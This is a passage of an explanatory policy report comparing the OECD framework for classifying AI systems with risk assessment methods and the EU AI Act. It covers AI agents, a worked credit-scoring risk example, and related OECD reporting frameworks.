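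The framework has no criterion for generality, a system's ability to perform several tasks, including some its developers did not train it for. The OECD suggests combining three criteria instead: the scale of the data, how the model is developed and maintained, and whether the system combines tasks. All three are conditional, so a user may leave them all blank. The experts' answers also show that these criteria distinguish poorly between general and narrow systems.

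| Criterion | GPT-3 | AlphaGo Zero | Credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of data | Very large | Large or very large, to be determined | Small or medium |
| Development and maintenance | Context-dependent | Context-dependent | Context-dependent |
| Combines tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On these answers, a program that can only play Go is almost as general as GPT-3.

Classifying by application makes sense for harms that depend on use, such as bad medical advice. It works less well for a flaw in the model itself, which can affect every product built on it. The framework has no separate form for the shared model, whereas the EU AI Act has rules for general-purpose models.

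Part of the difficulty is deciding where a model ends and a system begins. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 policy and technical documents. They found that most definitions in standards and regulation derive from OECD texts, and that these texts had blurred the boundary over time. The OECD defined a model in 2022 as a representation of a system's environment, but in 2024 called it a "core component" that a system uses to turn inputs into outputs.

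Sun and colleagues attribute the shift to changes in technology. In older designs, a model predicted how the world would respond to an action, and another part of the system chose what to do. Large language models carry out tasks and make decisions themselves, and it is not obvious what they represent. After its initial training, GPT-3 is arguably a model of the text it learned from, but further training to make it a better assistant moves it away from that text.

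They propose that a neural-network model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. This would clear up the GPT-3 entry, because examples in a prompt would not count as a change to the model. It would also make it easier to tell who should be responsible for a problem. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court held the developer of the chatbot AlienChat responsible for obscene output because components added around the model had elicited it. The framework has 11 criteria for the model but none for added components such as standing instructions or content filters, so two chatbots with the same model but very different safeguards could be classified the same way.

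### Agents

AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps and use tools such as a web browser or an email account, are even harder to fit into the framework. The 2022 OECD report anticipated networks of agents and warned that their effects would be difficult to predict and test. But its summary form has only one question on this, whether the system combines several tasks and actions, and the answer is "yes" for both a credit-scoring system and a factory system.

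The OECD's blog post about its February 2026 paper on agentic AI, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, explains the main distinction between AI agents and agentic AI. An AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. Agentic AI generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide up a complex goal and work on it over a longer period with little supervision.

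The paper also separates autonomy from agency, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* (2026). Autonomy is acting without direct human involvement, as a thermostat does, while agency involves forming goals, reasoning about the long term and adapting a strategy. The framework records only autonomy, so a thermostat and an agent that plans its own work for a week could both score "high".

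The paper describes the same four levels of autonomy as the 2022 framework, from none to high. That keeps the two documents compatible, but a single level is a poor summary of an agent's behaviour. An office assistant might search the web freely (high autonomy), send routine emails unless someone objects (medium), and ask permission before paying an invoice (low). *Mind the Gap* (2026) criticises treating autonomy as a scale more broadly, arguing that the important change is from producing one output to working in a loop with tools. On this account, regulators need to look at what limits an agent, such as its permissions and the isolated environment in which it runs.

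The framework also has no question about a system's objective. PPC Land reports that all 18 sources in the OECD's review of definitions mention objectives, while only four mention data and input. The framework devotes nine criteria to data and input. Data still matter for privacy and bias, but a description of an agent that omits its goal lacks basic information.

The OECD post suggests that future typologies could distinguish agents by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact. Until such a typology exists, a user of the 2022 framework can classify the agent as it is used in a specific job, note its goal and the tools it can use, and give an autonomy level for each type of action. If the form allows only one level, the highest is the safer choice.

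## From a classification to a risk assessment

People who agree on every answer in a classification can still disagree about how risky the system is. To settle on a risk level, an assessor also needs to know how likely and how severe each harm is and what safeguards are already in place, and needs a rule for combining all this information.

### What the assessor has to add

The OECD ends its report with three criteria that typically determine a risk level:

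- scale, meaning how serious the harm would be and how probable;
- scope, meaning how broadly the system applies, for example how many people it affects;
- optionality, meaning how much choice people have about being subject to its effects.

Only optionality carries over directly from the framework. Scope roughly corresponds to breadth of deployment, although that criterion does not count people. "Scale" is confusing because the framework also uses it elsewhere to mean the size of a dataset. The term also merges severity and probability, which need different evidence. A bank can ask people how a refusal harms them, but it needs error rates to know how often it refuses someone wrongly.

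The credit-scoring example gives an assessor a start on most of these points.

| Needed for a risk level | Answers that help | What the assessor must add |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Possible impact on non-discrimination, property and economic rights; critical function | What a wrongful refusal costs an applicant, and for how long |
| Likelihood | Data appropriate but of unknown quality; model evolves in use | Error rates, overall and for each group of applicants |
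| Scope | Consumers affected; broad deployment | Number of applicants a year |
| Optionality | No opt-out | Whether applicants can contest a refusal or borrow elsewhere |
| Safeguards | Low autonomy; evaluation methods exist | Whether staff really review refusals, and how often anyone tests the model |
| Combining rule | None | How much each answer counts, and which combinations are unacceptable |

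Suppose a bank scores 200,000 applicants a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them, or 2,000 people. The error rate is 3% for the 40,000 applicants from an ethnic minority and 0.5% for the other 160,000, so the minority makes up a fifth of the applicants but 1,200 of the 2,000 wrongful refusals. The classification would be the same if both groups had a rate of 1%, since "possible impact" on non-discrimination covers both cases. It would also be the same if the bank added a review that caught 60% of the mistakes and cut the total to 800.

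Real figures are hard to get because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To get them, it would have to recheck a sample of refusals by hand or lend to a few people it would normally turn down.

### Combining the answers

The OECD's consultation draft combined answers by giving each one points and adding them up. The final report cautions that the criteria may depend on one another, and it leaves how to aggregate them to later work.

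A points system has a serious problem because the answers to the framework's questions are not independent. A credit-scoring system would get points for supporting a critical function, for affecting economic rights and for affecting people's income, but all three partly reflect the fact that people need loans, so adding the points would count that fact too heavily. Adding points would also give too little weight to answers that make each other worse. For example, the lack of an opt-out matters more if the system refuses people automatically and nobody is in a position to notice a mistake. Finally, a system's maturity and good documentation could offset discrimination against applicants in the total.

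An assessor could instead let the single worst answer determine the level. That prevents good answers from cancelling out bad ones, but it would put many systems at the highest level, since most systems that deal with people could affect some right. A rule about combinations would probably work better, such as assigning the highest level to any critical system that acts with high autonomy and gives people no way to contest the result. This fits the OECD's concern about autonomy in critical functions. The assessor would still need to make a value judgment, which the framework can't supply, about which combinations to tolerate.

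The OECD planned to test candidate criteria on systems with clearly different levels of risk and, where possible, to calibrate them with records of real incidents. The tests would at least show whether the criteria wrongly ranked a film recommender as riskier than a tool for diagnosing cancer.

### How the EU AI Act assigns a level

The EU AI Act mostly assigns risk levels to uses instead of scoring individual systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The Act bans nine practices as unacceptable. The latest ban, on generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

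According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can become high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under listed EU legislation and needs a third-party safety assessment. It can also fall under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education and essential services.

Here is how credit scoring fares at each step:

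1. **Prohibited practices.** The list includes social scoring but not ordinary credit scoring.
2. **Product law.** Scoring software is not a safety component of a regulated product, so this route does not apply.
3. **Annex III.** Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those for detecting financial fraud. A system that scores only companies falls outside it.
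4. **Exemptions.** A listed system can escape the high-risk level if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Credit scoring uses personal data to evaluate someone's financial reliability, which is a textbook case of profiling.

Consumer credit scoring is therefore high-risk regardless of how accurate it is or who makes the final decision. Having an employee review every score would lower the system's autonomy on the OECD scale but not its risk level under the Act. The bank's other safeguards would not lower that level either, because the Act requires safeguards for systems already classified as high-risk.

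Like the OECD classification, a risk level under the EU's 2024 AI Act is not a full risk assessment. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to estimate and evaluate that system's risks, and Article 27 requires lenders that use AI credit scoring to assess its impact on fundamental rights. A bank could reuse several of its OECD classification answers in the Article 27 assessment, including whom the system affects and how much human oversight there is.

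None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the European leasing trade body Leaseurope, confirms that the delay covers systems for judging people's creditworthiness.

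The European Commission has also been late with its advice on classifying systems. Under Article 6, it had to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) came out only in May.

### Adding a use to the high-risk list

The Act comes closest to the OECD's approach in Article 7, which lets the Commission add uses to Annex III. A new use must belong to one of the areas already listed and pose at least as great a risk as the existing uses. Article 7(2) lists eleven factors for making that comparison, and most have some counterpart in the OECD framework.

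| Factor in Article 7(2) | Closest OECD criteria |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Tasks; business function |
| Extent of use | Breadth of deployment |
| Nature and amount of data, especially sensitive data | Rights in data; identifiability; scale |
| Autonomy, and whether a human can override the system | Action autonomy |
| Harm already caused, or serious concern that it is likely | None |
| Intensity of possible harm, and how many people or which groups it could affect | Partly human rights, well-being and impacted stakeholders |
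| People's dependence on the outcome, especially if they cannot opt out | Optionality |
| Imbalance of power, or people's vulnerability | Partly impacted stakeholders |
| How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome | Redress |
| Size and likelihood of benefits | Partly human rights and well-being |
| Existing legal remedies and protections | None |

An assessor also has to add past harm and existing protection to a classification, since these two factors have no counterpart in the framework. The Act is more precise about severity than the framework is.

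This overlap doesn't show that the Act derives from the framework. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, ten months before the OECD published its final report, and the proposal already included the inability to opt out as a factor. The OECD report cites the proposal and its four risk levels as existing work. It credits a related idea, "switchability", to a 2020 publication by the AI Ethics Impact Group, a project led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung. Commission officials contributed to the OECD group, so the Act and the framework may have influenced each other. The Act's recitals support a narrower link, stating that the Act's definition of an AI system should align closely with the work of international organisations.

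General-purpose models have separate rules. According to the EU-OSHA (2024) summary of the Act, providers must prepare technical documentation and pass information on to companies that build on their models. The summary also lists criteria for identifying models with "systemic risk". A product built on a general-purpose model can still be high-risk because of its use, for example if a bank used it to score borrowers.

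### Many answers or a single level

Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023), in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, offer a helpful way to compare the two approaches. They reviewed earlier attempts to classify AI systems and found three basic models:

- A switch sorts systems into those that count as AI and those that do not.
- A ladder ranks systems by risk and attaches stricter rules to each higher level.
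- A matrix describes systems along several dimensions. The OECD framework is their main example, although they discuss a version with four dimensions.

The Act combines a switch, its definition of an AI system, with a ladder of risk levels. Mökander and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a 2018 proposal by the German Data Ethics Commission, whose five levels run from no special measures to a complete or partial ban. At the fourth level, systems with "serious" potential for harm might need a live interface for continuous monitoring by a regulator.

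They judge each model by whether it is fit for its purpose, simple to apply and stable over time. In their view, the matrix is the most comprehensive and the best at showing which precautions suit a particular system. But it takes a lot of staff time, its categories may go out of date, and it doesn't quickly show whether a system needs extra oversight. The ladder is more stable because it does not depend on a particular technology, but someone has to assess the risk before choosing a level.

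There are far too many combinations of answers for a regulator to turn a matrix into rules by specifying precautions for each one. Just four of the 37 criteria produce 128 combinations, because optionality, breadth of deployment and autonomy have four levels each and criticality has two. Any workable scheme has to group the combinations, and grouping them by seriousness produces ranked tiers.

A single risk level is better for deciding who has legal duties, because a company needs to know whether a rule applies to it. The level is much less useful for deciding what to do next. Credit scoring, exam marking and CV sorting can all be high-risk under the Act, but they need different tests and ways to appeal. A bank that knows its system is high-risk still has to describe the data, the model and the people affected before it can choose sensible precautions.

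The claim that risk ladders are more stable looks doubtful for the EU AI Act, whose risk levels depend heavily on named uses. Legislators added a ninth prohibited practice less than two years after the Act entered into force. The OECD framework has gone longer without amendment, though partly because nobody has updated it for AI agents.

Mökander and colleagues also warn that organisations have reasons to understate their own risks. Executives may want to cut costs, and developers may prefer to deal with a problem quietly rather than invite scrutiny that could end their project. This concern applies to the exemptions in Article 6, because the provider decides whether its system qualifies. The main check is the provider's duty to document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the law as amended in July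 2026, still lists both the exemption and the duty to document it. An OECD classification could make such reasoning easier to check if someone other than the provider verified the answers.

### Who has used the framework

The most likely case of real adoption is in British healthcare. According to the OECD, the medicines regulator MHRA and the health institute NICE were adapting the framework in 2022. NICE evaluates whether technologies work and are worth their cost, so describing them in a common way could help it decide which ones need a closer look. But the OECD was describing work in progress, and its account does not show that either body made the framework a lasting part of its procedures or that the classifications changed any decision.

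The US standards agency NIST borrowed the framework's structure but did not adopt its classification method. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations, credits the OECD for a diagram of the five dimensions, which NIST modified to emphasise testing and to describe the system's context more generally. NIST uses the diagram to show who is involved at each stage of a system's life. An organisation can follow the NIST guide without answering any of the OECD's 37 questions.

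The framework suits registers of AI systems, which need short, comparable descriptions. In earlier interviews with managers and developers, Mökander and colleagues found that organisations often could not produce a list of the AI systems they used. However, the OECD did not name a register that had adopted its criteria, and the EU's database for high-risk systems follows the AI Act's categories.

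### What became of the promised risk method

In 2022 the OECD expected its next phase of work to build on the classification and produce an "actionable AI system risk methodology", a plan it also announced when it launched the framework. No method for turning the 37 answers into a risk level seems to have followed.

The closest the OECD comes to a method for turning a classification into a risk assessment is probably *Advancing Accountability in AI* (2023), which organises risk management into four steps: define, assess, treat and govern. A classification would be useful in the first step, when an organisation sets out what the system is and whom it affects. The report describes a process but leaves organisations to choose their own thresholds.

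The classification had a clearer influence on incident reporting. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) groups its 29 criteria under the classification's five dimensions and additional headings for the incident and the harm it caused. Reports include the severity of the harm, which fills one of the classification's main gaps. If enough organisations reported incidents this way, an assessor could check whether systems with certain classifications, such as high autonomy and no opt-out, cause more harm. To estimate the probability of harm, the assessor would also need to know how many similar systems were running without trouble.

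The OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework fills another gap by covering the governance of the organisations behind AI systems. The OECD developed it at the G7's request, and companies use it voluntarily to publish how they manage risk. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) analyses 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. The framework's seven themes, which include risk evaluation, security and incident management, come from a G7 code of conduct, not from the five dimensions. Each report describes an organisation's practices, while a classification describes one system in one setting. An assessor could use both, but a company's general policy on testing is weak evidence that it tested a particular credit-scoring model.

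The Hiroshima framework has more in common with the EU's rules. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80% of its questions concern requirements that the EU regime also covers, and that 58% of those show strong or partial alignment. That is about 46% of all the questions, so a company could reuse much of its evidence but would still need to add a good deal.

More recently, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, question whether likelihood and severity are always the right place to start. Writing on the OECD's AI blog in a personal capacity, they point out that many emerging risks have little historical evidence, that models change quickly, and that tests don't always predict how a system will behave in use. They discuss a guide that recommends reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and staying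 able to adapt.

This argument is stronger for new kinds of AI agents than for credit scoring, where lenders have long records of loans and defaults. By the same argument, the classification may be useful without a risk score. If an agent runs a critical service, acts without human involvement and leaves people no way to opt out, a regulator has good reason to require a manual fallback even before anyone can estimate how often the agent will fail.
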